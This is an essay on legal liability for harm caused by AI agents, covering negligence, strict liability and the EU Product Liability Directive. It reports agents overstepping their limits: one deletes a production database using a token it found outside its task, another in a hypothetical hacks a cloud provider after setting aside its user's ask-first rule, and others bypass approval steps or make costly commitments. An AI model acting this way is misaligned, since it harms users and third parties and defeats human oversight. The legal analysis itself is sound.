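Every company involved in one of the best-known agent failures of 2026 was known in advance, so rules about delegates would not have prevented it. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that its customers depend on. A hosting company, Railway, kept the database on its servers. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described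 the deletion a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

By his account, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. This required a token, a string of characters that works like a key, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single command, which took nine seconds to delete the volume, including the live database and its backups.

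Each of the four companies fits one of IMDA's categories fairly well:

| Firm | Nearest category | What it controlled | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deployer | The project's rules, where it kept its tokens, any backups of its own | Leaving a powerful token where the agent could find it; having no recent backup elsewhere |
| Cursor | System provider | The agent's tools, standing instructions and approval steps | Letting the agent run a destructive command without approval |
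| Anthropic | Model developer | The training that shapes how the model follows instructions | Releasing a model that would go beyond its task in this way |
| Railway | Tooling provider | What each token could do, how deletion worked, where it stored backups | Deleting live data immediately, without confirmation |

PocketOS had chosen every link in this chain beforehand (Cursor, the model and Railway), but the agent chose the token at run time. A map that listed only companies would have left the token out, so the mapper should also ask which tokens and passwords an agent can reach, and what each one allows. PocketOS could not have answered the second part. Crane says he created the token to manage web domains and had no idea it could delete a volume. Railway knew what its tokens could do, but its system treated the agent's command like one from any other script.

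Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed. He called Railway's failures arguably worse, because they affected every customer who kept live data there. He complained that Railway deleted volumes without asking for confirmation, stored backups on the same volume as the data, gave every token full powers, and encouraged customers to connect AI agents to this system. He left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later article. He said his own company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do.

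Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab acknowledged that the agent's command had taken effect immediately through an older route, while the same deletion on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since added the delay to the older route. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, was less conciliatory. In a statement quoted in Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), he attributed the incident to a "rogue customer AI" with a fully powered token. ABC asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) that it had seen no statement from either company.

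Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how much access the tokens gave. Crane wrote that all of them had full powers. Abdelwahab says customers could restrict a token to one project or environment, but admits that the process didn't make this obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. Both may be partly right, because the restrictions he describes limit where a token works and not what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the live site's data.

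Railway was probably in the best position to prevent the loss. PocketOS could have protected itself by storing its tokens more carefully, but a 48-hour delay protects every Railway customer, including those who have left a token in the wrong file. Railway had already built that delay but had not applied it to the route the agent used.

Railway also had the means to recover the data. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, and more than thirty hours after the deletion Railway still had not told him whether it could recover the rest. Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site. Cooper and Crane got in touch on the Sunday, two days after the deletion, and Railway restored the data within thirty minutes, as both men later confirmed. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares the case with two earlier deletions, at SaaStr in July 2025 and DataTalks.Club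 in February 2026. In all three, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach. If PocketOS had found out beforehand who could undo a deletion, and how quickly, it might have avoided much of the delay.

Railway's statements confirm that an agent found a token on the customer's machine and used it to delete a live volume, and that the token had the widest possible access. Other details come only from Crane, including the deletion's nine-second duration, the safety rules he had given the agent and the harm to his customers. He also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model composed it after the event, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*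 warns that such accounts can be incomplete or misleading. The rule the agent quoted also fits the case poorly, because it forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, and the command that deleted the volume was not a git command.

PocketOS and its customers bore the loss. Crane wrote that on the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. He spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on how to document such losses for insurers, classes the damage as PocketOS's own and says any liability to its customers depends on what it promised them in their contracts. The paper treats the backups as lost, but the classification still makes sense for the days of disruption. Crane said he had contacted lawyers. Neither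 Leib nor Tom's Hardware reports any payment from the other three companies to PocketOS or the rental firms.

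## Whom the injured person can sue for carelessness

Nobody can sue an AI agent. IMDA's working group took it as settled that AI agents are not legal persons, so an agent owes no duties and has no money to pay damages. A refused applicant, or a car rental firm that lost its bookings, has to show that what the software did counts as the act or fault of some person or company.

Identifying whom to sue is fairly easy when an agent does as it was told, because a court can "look through" the agent, in the group's phrase, to whoever gave the instruction. It is much harder when the agent does something nobody asked for.

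In law, an "agent" is a person or company with authority to act on behalf of another, called the principal. C can be an agent in this sense, but its software cannot. Below, *legal agent* always means a person or company.

Most claims about carelessness are claims in *negligence*. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that its conduct fell below the standard of a reasonable person in its position, and that this caused a foreseeable kind of loss.

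### A company and its own chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is a simple case of attributing a chatbot's statements to the company that uses it. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked from that answer ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare within days. Air Canada admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but it did not refund the difference.

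Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, and had failed to do so. It also had not explained why customers should check one part of its site against another. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

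Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not need any. Moffatt had no lawyer and proved the chatbot's mistake with a screenshot. That is encouraging for people harmed by opaque software, but the facts were unusually favorable to the claimant. Moffatt dealt with only one company, which had sold the tickets, and nobody raised the question of who had built the chatbot. Small-claims decisions of this kind also do not bind other courts.

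The claim also depended on Moffatt reading a false statement and acting on it. B's agent relied on C's record, but the refused applicant never saw it, so the applicant needs a different kind of negligence claim.

### What a company knows when its program acts

Whether a company must bear a loss can depend on what it knew, and a program acting overnight may do something nobody at the company knows about until morning. The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a contract dispute.

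Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing orders that kept its market liquid. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped supplying orders. The exchange's software then treated two traders who had borrowed ether as unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That price came from a program run by B2C2, a trading firm. When the market was nearly empty, the program defaulted to 10 bitcoin per ether, though the going rate was about 0.04. In thirteen trades, B2C2 received about 3,090 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

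Quoine's main defence was mistake. A court can undo a contract if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew it, so the judges had to decide what B2C2 knew. Because the programs were *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, the majority looked at the mind of Maxime Boonen, who had written B2C2's program. B2C2 won on the contract because the judges found that Boonen had not known that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and had not set it to take advantage of them. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened.

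As a safeguard, the majority took into account everything the programmer, or whoever runs the program, learns up to the moment of the contract. A firm that discovers a fault and leaves its program running to exploit it therefore cannot claim ignorance.

Jonathan Mance, dissenting, wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". He thought it artificial to search for knowledge of a mistake in the mind of someone who had finished his coding months before the mistake happened. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. Boonen had shown what he thought at 6.15 the next morning, when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

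IMDA's group considers it an open question whether the majority's approach extends to agents built on language models. These agents can make choices that no programmer contemplated, so examining the programmer's state of mind may reveal nothing, and the company in control of the agent could use that to disclaim the agent's actions. Mance's approach prevents this, but it would leave traders less sure which of their deals would stand.

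Negligence is closer to Mance's approach, because it depends on both what the company's staff actually knew and what a reasonable company would have known. The majority's point about timing also applies. L may be blameless when it starts using A's assistant, but once an applicant has proved a mix-up to L, L is running the assistant with knowledge of the fault, and a court would expect L to do something about it.

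### Suing the supplier instead of the user

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. He got none of them and was often rejected within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) traces how Mobley's claim against Workday has survived even though Mobley applied to the employers, not to Workday. American discrimination statutes bind employers and define an employer to include "any agent" of one. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that a supplier could be liable as a legal agent if employers had delegated part of their hiring to it. As alleged, Workday's software took part in the hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria by rote.

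*Mobley v. Workday* is a discrimination case, not a negligence case. Judge Lin dismissed the claims of deliberate discrimination but allowed those based on *disparate impact* to proceed, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. The case matters for delegation chains because it gives an outsider a way to sue the company behind the one that turned them down.

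Opacity is a weak point in the theory. Under the general American law of agency, a legal agent acts subject to its principal's control, but an employer cannot inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise them as they run. On a strict reading, a supplier that reveals less therefore looks less like a legal agent, so secrecy protects it. Chang replies that a right of control is enough, even if the principal seldom uses it. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract.

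A court may accept that answer, but on its own it would cover far too many companies, since nearly every customer can cancel a contract or ignore a product's recommendations. The theory therefore depends mainly on another distinction Chang draws, between suppliers that take a substantive part in a decision and those that merely provide a tool, such as a database with no scoring. In the tenant chain, A's assistant recommends refusals and B's agent judges applicants, so both companies take part in the decision. C made the mistake, but it is the company least likely to be liable under this theory because it only returns records.

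Workday can also argue from recent changes in American public law. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to government agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and Workday has already used that decision to attack the age-discrimination claims. In January 2025 the federal employment regulator withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. Chang thinks the theory that Workday is a legal agent is safe from these changes, because it rests on the ordinary legal meaning of a word in the statute rather than on the regulator.

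No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Lin preliminarily allowed the age claims to proceed collectively, in a case that may involve about 1.1 billion applications. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), in June 2026 she let most of the plaintiffs' amended claims proceed, including a claim that the software screens people out for signs of illness or disability, such as gaps in their employment. She also held that California's law could protect applicants in other states, because Workday had allegedly acted from its headquarters in California. Workday calls the claims false and says its tools do not make hiring decisions.

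On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse the wider class actions that the plaintiffs want and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. In its filings, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also says that two companies built the three disputed features, using different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them itself. The hearing on the age group is set for 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

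The November argument should worry anyone harmed through a chain of agents. If every customer's set-up is different, a court may decide that the applicants have too little in common to sue together, and few of them could afford to sue alone. The differences would be even greater in a chain whose members change from one application to the next. According to Claims Journal, there have been few lawsuits over AI hiring tools so far, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing that an employer used one.

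### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has now ruled out Air Canada's argument by statute. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Yao (2026) stresses in *Acting with AI* that the Act removes autonomy only as a standalone excuse. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it or that somebody else was at fault. Connecticut has a narrower rule, SB 5, which according to Mills has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026.

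AB 316 probably changes less than it seems to. Air Canada lost without any such statute, and the refused applicant's main problem was never that companies could blame the AI. Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, objects that the Act does not specify which company loses that defence when three companies' systems interact. Under the Act's wording they all lose it, because each developed or used AI. But in a Californian court, L, A, B and C could each still argue that another of them was careless, and the Act has no rule for choosing between them.

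### When agents choose one another

Courts have long had methods for dividing responsibility between firms. Srinivasan argues that three of these methods work less well once software chooses the firms.

The *component-parts doctrine* protects the maker of a sound part. If a factory sells good bolts and a customer builds a dangerous machine with them, the customer is normally responsible for the machine. Srinivasan objects that the doctrine presupposes fixed parts that somebody chose in advance. B's agent picked C's agent while handling an application, so a court would have to decide whether B had "assembled" something whose parts it never specified.

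B would have a poor case for denying it, because B designed its agent to find parts. A restaurant is similarly responsible for its soup even if it buys whatever fish the market has that morning. The doctrine would not protect C either, because its part was faulty. The doctrine is less help to a claimant when every part is sound and only the combination fails, as with the two companies that wrote dates in different orders. Both agents work as intended, so the claimant would have to show that whoever let them connect should have tested them together.

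*Employer-style liability* makes an employer pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work. Srinivasan finds it difficult to apply because it depends on a principal who authorised the work. L authorised A's assistant, but nobody at L authorised anything at C. The companies in the chain are also independent contractors, and clients are not usually liable for a contractor's carelessness. But a client can be liable for choosing its contractor badly. This seems a more promising claim against B, whose agent may have read nothing about C beyond its agent card.

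Yao applies the law on employees to a single agent that strays from its instructions. In one of his examples, a user asked an agent to arrange a talk, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While the user slept, the agent committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Courts already distinguish between an employee who does the job badly and one who goes off on a "frolic" of their own, for which the employer is not liable. Yao would use the log of the interaction to find the point where the agent left the task its user had authorised.

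The comparison with employees fails when an agent acts outside its assigned task. If a delivery driver borrows the van to visit a friend and hits a cyclist, the employer may not be liable, but the cyclist can still sue the driver. A victim cannot sue an AI agent, so Yao turns to the developer under product-liability rules that do not require fault. An older problem is that employer-style liability normally requires a wrong committed by the employee, and software cannot commit one because it owes no duties.

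*Joint liability*, which lets a court order any one of several wrongdoers to pay the whole loss, would suit the applicant best. But the applicant would first have to prove that each defendant's carelessness contributed to the loss, and Srinivasan observes that most systems of agents keep no usable record of what passed between them. American courts can also hold people liable for acting together. Yao traces this to rules about people who share a common plan or substantially help another's wrongdoing. Two companies whose software first made contact a second ago have no common plan, and B helped C only by being its customer.

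Srinivasan wants legislators to settle in advance who is liable. They could make every company liable for the whole loss, divide the loss by fault, or presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. The presumption would need to define "orchestrating agent" carefully, because in the tenant chain A's assistant sends out the screening work but B's agent chooses C. The presumption ought to fall on B, which set up the choice and could have checked the record it got back.

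### The assistant that broke into a cloud provider

IMDA's group worked through a negligence claim using an invented case. Company Y sells a personal assistant agent that can operate a computer. Y's terms warn that the agent may take unexpected actions and that users remain responsible for them. Alice, a customer, lets the agent read a document that contains her personal and card details and is stored with a cloud provider, Z. With each new task, she tells the agent to ask before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

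One day she tells it to book her a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent cannot open the document because Z's service is down for maintenance at that hour, so it hacks into Z's servers. The break-in causes further downtime and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning, the agent classes the hack as a high-impact action on which it would normally consult Alice, but notes that she is asleep and that the class may soon be full. Z and the other customers want compensation.

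**Duty.** The group generally agreed that carelessness by anyone in the chain could foreseeably harm Z and its customers. Singapore's courts also require *proximity*, a sufficiently close and direct relationship. Y had no dealings with the people whose files leaked, and if it owed them a duty, it might owe one to everybody. The group's best reply was that companies like Y intend their products for large-scale use, and that people already expect them to fix security flaws after release. Some members added that a company with more control over an agent is closer to the agent's potential victims. Z seems to have a better claim to proximity than its customers, since the agent was using Z's service on Alice's behalf.

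**Breach.** Here the group took each party's area of control and asked what reasonable care would have required within it. This is a condensed version of the result:

| Party | What care might have required | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training the model to follow instructions; safeguards against illegal acts; disclosing known weaknesses | It cannot anticipate every use |
| Tool provider | Blocking websites known to be harmful | Its browser tool worked as intended |
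| Y | Testing the agent; approval steps; warning of remaining risks | It had warned Alice in general terms |
| Alice | Telling the agent to ask first; watching what it does | She had told it to ask, and constant watching is a heavy burden |
| Z | Industry-standard security | It had that, but perhaps it should also have guarded against agents |

Members disagreed about how much to expect of model developers. Some would limit the developers' duty to general risks, such as fabricated answers and leaked data, because nobody can plan for every use of a general model. Others thought developers should have to do the most to make a model safe because they control it. The group suggested holding Alice to the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", which she probably met.

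Y's warning may narrow its duty, though the group worried that users would bear every risk if every company disclaimed all of them. But Z, unlike Alice, never accepted Y's terms.

**Causation.** The agent's written reasoning helps Alice because it suggests that a firmer instruction would have made no difference, since the agent recognised her rule and set it aside. But such reasoning can be misleading, and the group did not agree on how far a court should trust it. Members also disagreed about how serious the general problem of proof is. Some thought courts could manage it as they do in other complicated cases, while others thought it was far more serious than in those cases.

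Under the rule of remoteness, a defendant is liable only for types of harm that were reasonably foreseeable, though the exact way the harm came about need not have been. The group's example was a trading agent that loses money by stealing from other users' accounts. Its deployer might never have imagined theft but could certainly have foreseen financial loss, and that could be enough. On this view, an agent's strange behaviour seldom allows anyone to escape liability. However, hacking is arguably an abnormal escalation for an assistant that books restaurants, and an agent that can do almost anything may one day cause a type of harm that nobody expected.

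Some members took the more radical position that agents' unpredictability is itself foreseeable, because everyone in the business knows about it. On this view, whoever builds, deploys or uses an agent might be taken to have accepted the risk. These members pointed out that an agent's freedom is a design choice, such as giving it a web browser. Others replied that foreseeability would remain a problem unless someone could name the type of harm. Yao finds a similar argument in the American literature, that failures of AI systems are foreseeable as a class. He accepts that this helps to establish a duty, but not that it shows how to divide the fault among several parties.

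The sceptics have the stronger argument. If expecting that "something unforeseen may happen" counts as foresight, remoteness no longer limits liability, and a rule about carelessness turns into liability without fault. But the sceptics' own test is becoming easier to meet. One member told the group about a real agent that had fixed a software bug and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix. Alice's agent did much the same on a larger scale, and the agent at PocketOS used a token that nobody had given it for the task. After reports like these, a company that sells such an agent can hardly claim it was unforeseeable that the agent would force its way past an obstacle when nobody was there to ask. The resulting harm is foreseeable too, since leaked files and identity theft are familiar results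 of a break-in.

The group accepted that everybody in the story might have taken reasonable care, in which case negligence law would leave the loss with Z and its customers. Most members still thought existing law could deal with many cases involving agents.

### The refused applicant's claim

The tenant chain raises different difficulties. Remoteness is no obstacle, because a company that sells tenant records can easily foresee that a wrong record will make somebody lose a home. Breach is no obstacle either if C matched people on surname and date of birth alone.

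The applicant would have most trouble showing that C owed them a duty of care. C never dealt with the applicant, and common-law courts are wary of negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as the cost of a hotel or a higher rent elsewhere. But they do make exceptions. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), Britain's highest court allowed a man to sue over a careless reference that a company he had worked for gave to a prospective employer. C's record works much like a reference, but C had no earlier relationship with the applicant. In the United States the applicant might avoid this problem, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that compile such reports to follow reasonable procedures to make them accurate.

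A claim against B would raise the same doubt about whether B owed the applicant a duty of care. If it did, the applicant could allege that B failed to check whose record it had received, and that it let software choose a supplier without finding out how that supplier matched names.

The applicant's best claim is against C, although C is the company they are least likely to find. A claim against L, the obvious defendant, is weaker because a landlord or letting agency is generally free to turn people away for any reason the law does not forbid, and it may owe them no duty to decide carefully.

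## When liability does not depend on fault

A company is *strictly liable* when it has to pay for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. In the classic English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The owner had not been careless himself, but he had to pay because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped. Some members of IMDA's working group thought an AI agent's unexpected behaviour resembled such an escape, but others were reluctant to class agents as dangerous things.

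Strict liability places the loss on somebody who can look inside the agent and fix it, whereas in a negligence claim a company benefits if nobody can see how its agent works. The refused applicant would not have to show which company was careless. They would usually still have to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, and both can be hard to prove if they cannot see how the agent works.

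### What the EU's new directive covers

The most important new law of this kind is the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It applies to products that a business first sells or puts to use after 8 December 2026. (The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date from 9 December.) It replaces a 1985 directive, which still covers older products. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses, notes that lawyers used to dispute whether software was a product.

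The directive settles that dispute by treating software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it is stored on a device or runs in the cloud. The agents of A, B and C would all qualify as products, even though L never installs any of them. Free, open-source software falls outside the directive unless somebody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

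Information is not a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper defective. C might therefore argue that it supplied only a wrong record. But the record accurately described a stranger. The mistake was in the software that matched it to the applicant, and the new directive covers damage that software causes by running.

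Several kinds of company can be liable:

- the manufacturer of a defective product, including a company that develops software for its own use or puts its own brand on somebody else's
- the maker of a defective component, if the product's manufacturer connected it or agreed to its connection
- the importer, or the manufacturer's authorised representative, if the manufacturer is outside the EU
- anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it to use
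- a distributor, if no liable company in the EU is identifiable and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of a request.

L is not a manufacturer because it only uses A's assistant, but it could become one by presenting the assistant to applicants under its own brand.

It is harder to determine whether C's agent is a component of B's product when B's agent delegates to it at run time. Under the directive, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, so a company whose software supports A2A has not accepted responsibility for every agent that might contact it. B would have trouble relying on this argument, because B built its agent to make such connections and the agent made this one. C's software is also a product, so C could be liable whether or not that software is a component of B's product.

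A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. For injuries the directive covers, this contradicts Matthias's conclusion that it is unfair to hold the makers of learning machines responsible. A warning does not make a defective product safe, so a notice like company Y's, that its agent may take unexpected actions, would not be enough to avoid liability.

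Manufacturers can still escape liability if they prove that even the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could leave a gap in liability, because the maker of a learning system might try it after a novel failure. C could not use it, because the flaw in its crude matching rule was easy to discover. Member states may drop the defence. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national laws by the law firm Reed Smith, Finland is keeping its long-standing exclusion, while Germany allows the defence for everything except genetically engineered products.

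### How an injured person proves a claim

The directive works best for physical injuries. Suppose L used the same three companies to sort repair requests. A tenant reports a smell of gas, C's agent files the report as routine, and an explosion injures the tenant. The tenant has to prove the injury, a defect in a product, and that the defect caused the injury. The directive makes this easier in three ways.

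Once the tenant sues and shows that the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from the information it holds and present them in an understandable form. It cannot automatically withhold evidence because it contains a trade secret, though the court can restrict who sees it. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence as required, the court presumes that the product was defective.

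The court also presumes a defect if the tenant shows that the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. A product that lacks a legally required log counts as breaking such a rule. Once the tenant establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury.

Even with the defendant's documents, the tenant may find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, particularly because the technology is complex. The tenant then only has to show that the defect, or the link, is likely. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that the difficulty exists but does not have to prove it.

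The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The third may also vary between countries, because the Swedish and Finnish drafts drop the word "excessive" (Faegre Drinker, *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, 2026). That would make claims easier, but the directive generally forbids member states from being stricter or more lenient than its text, so courts may have to decide whether the change is lawful.

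None of this helps the tenant find C. The duty to disclose applies to a defendant the tenant has already sued, and the directive leaves disclosure by outsiders, or before a trial, to national law. Joint liability partly makes up for this. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the tenant can recover the whole amount from any of them. A chose B's agent in advance and built its assistant around it, so the tenant has a good argument that A is liable for a defect in that agent, and perhaps for a defect further down the chain. A would then have to recover the money from the others. The three-year limit for suing also starts only when the injured person knows, or should know, which company is liable, although most claims expire ten years after the product first went on sale.

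No contract can limit or exclude liability to the injured person, and national law cannot cap it. The companies may still divide the cost among themselves. For example, a larger manufacturer can agree not to reclaim compensation from a small software maker, but the injured person keeps the right to sue both.

### Which losses and claimants it leaves out

The directive compensates only natural persons, not companies. Article 6 limits compensation to losses from three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work; and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. According to the preamble, pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to a claim.

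Most of the harms discussed so far fail this test:

| Claimant | Loss | Can they claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Hotel bills, higher rent | No | Purely economic loss |
| Refused applicant who becomes mentally ill | Therapy, earnings lost through illness | Possibly | Medically recognised psychological harm |
| PocketOS | Business database, days of disruption | No | A company, and its data was professional |
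| Driver who found no car waiting | A wasted journey | No | Purely economic loss |
| Z's customers in IMDA's case | Money lost to identity thieves | No | A leak does not destroy data, and the loss is economic |
| Private person whose agent deletes family photos | Cost of recovering them | Yes | Private data |

The applicant who falls ill would still have difficulty proving a defect. Software is defective if it lacks safety, not just if it performs poorly, and a court might doubt that anyone expects tenant-screening software to protect their mental health. Even if the claim succeeded, it would cover the losses that followed from the illness but not the extra rent, which the applicant would have paid even without falling ill.

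PocketOS could not claim, both because it is a company and because its data is professional. Making its founder the owner of the database would remove only the first obstacle. The rule for data is stricter than the rule for other property. If a self-employed plumber uses one laptop for work and for films, the laptop is covered but the customer files on it are not. The legislators explain that they made this rule to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. An owner who can restore files free of charge from a backup would also have little to recover.

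The directive therefore offers little to most people harmed by chains of agents that do office work, but it leaves other claims open. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and people can recover financial losses from a company that breaks the regulation unless the company proves it was not responsible. In the EU, attaching a stranger's record to the applicant's name would be a strong basis for such a claim against C.

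### Which countries have adopted it

The directive requires governments to change their own laws by 9 December 2026. By late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Another twelve had drafted legislation, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had shown no public progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October and took comments until 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not introduced a bill.

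If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally has to rely on its existing law, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. National courts should interpret that law in line with the directive where the law's wording allows. Januschewsky advises software makers to act as if the new rules already applied, since Austria has little freedom to change them.

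### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that do depend on fault. It would have let each country decide which losses count, so it could have covered purely financial losses and claims by companies as well as individuals. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

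The proposal would have let courts order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system, as the EU's AI Act defines it, to disclose evidence, even before the injured person had sued. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a duty meant to prevent the damage, the court would also have presumed that this failure affected the AI system's output, provided that the link was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the court would have presumed the link only where proving it was excessively difficult.

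The refused applicant might have used the first change to obtain records from A or B and so discover C, provided the screening agent counted as high-risk. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess creditworthiness but does not specifically mention tenant screening. The second change would have helped less, because the applicant's main difficulty is showing that C owed them a duty, and the proposal created no new duties of care.

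The officer at L would have been another obstacle. The proposal's preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only advised a person who then made the decision, on the theory that such harm is easy to trace to that person. This theory fits the tenant chain badly because the cause of the mistake is still hidden at C, even though an officer who approves a refusal without seeing the evidence is easy to identify.

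### Who should pay first

Singapore's product liability laws are narrow and do not cover losses from AI, so IMDA's group considered what a strict liability rule for agents might look like. It did not recommend one, and it warned against passing new product liability laws without further study.

One option is to make a defined set of parties jointly liable, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer. The injured person could claim from any of them, and they would then settle their shares in separate proceedings, partly according to how much control each had. Those proceedings would involve complex technical evidence and could take a long time, so the group considered naming one party to pay the victim first and then recover what it can from the rest. Lawmakers could choose that party for its wealth or its closeness to the harm, though the group's members expected the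 choice to be difficult.

In the tenant chain, L is the natural party to hold liable without fault, because applicants can find it and it can recheck refusals. If each of the hundred applicants wrongly refused each year loses 2,000 euros, L would owe 200,000 euros a year. If a thorough recheck cost 40 euros, L could recheck all 1,500 refusals for 60,000 euros and prevent most of the mistakes. At present L may owe the applicants nothing, so it has little financial reason to check.

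Members of the group raised three objections to strict liability. The first is *open-ended exposure*. Strict liability has traditionally applied to dangerous activities or to products with a limited purpose, but harm from an agent can spread widely and unpredictably. Companies might stay out of the market rather than accept a risk they cannot estimate. The group's possible answers were to restrict the rule to high-risk uses or consumer services, to cap the amount a company owes, or to limit liability to parties one or two steps apart in the chain.

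A cap of 50,000 euros on L's total annual bill would leave the applicants with a quarter of their losses on average. A cap of 5,000 euros per applicant would compensate all of them in full and still protect L from a single enormous claim, but L's total bill would depend on the number of mistakes.

Limiting liability to a set number of steps works badly for long chains. Counting from the applicant, L is one step away, A two, B three and C four. A two-step limit would cover L and A but protect C, the company that made the mistake. It would also give companies a reason to add intermediaries between themselves and the people they might harm. Limiting liability to high-risk uses instead avoids this problem, and a decision about somebody's home could reasonably count as one.

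The second objection is that careless users may take more risks with an agent if somebody else always pays. This is a good reason to reduce a careless user's own compensation, as the EU directive permits when the injured person is partly at fault, but not to deny compensation to outsiders. The applicant did not choose the agent, write its instructions or approve its output, and could not have used it more carefully.

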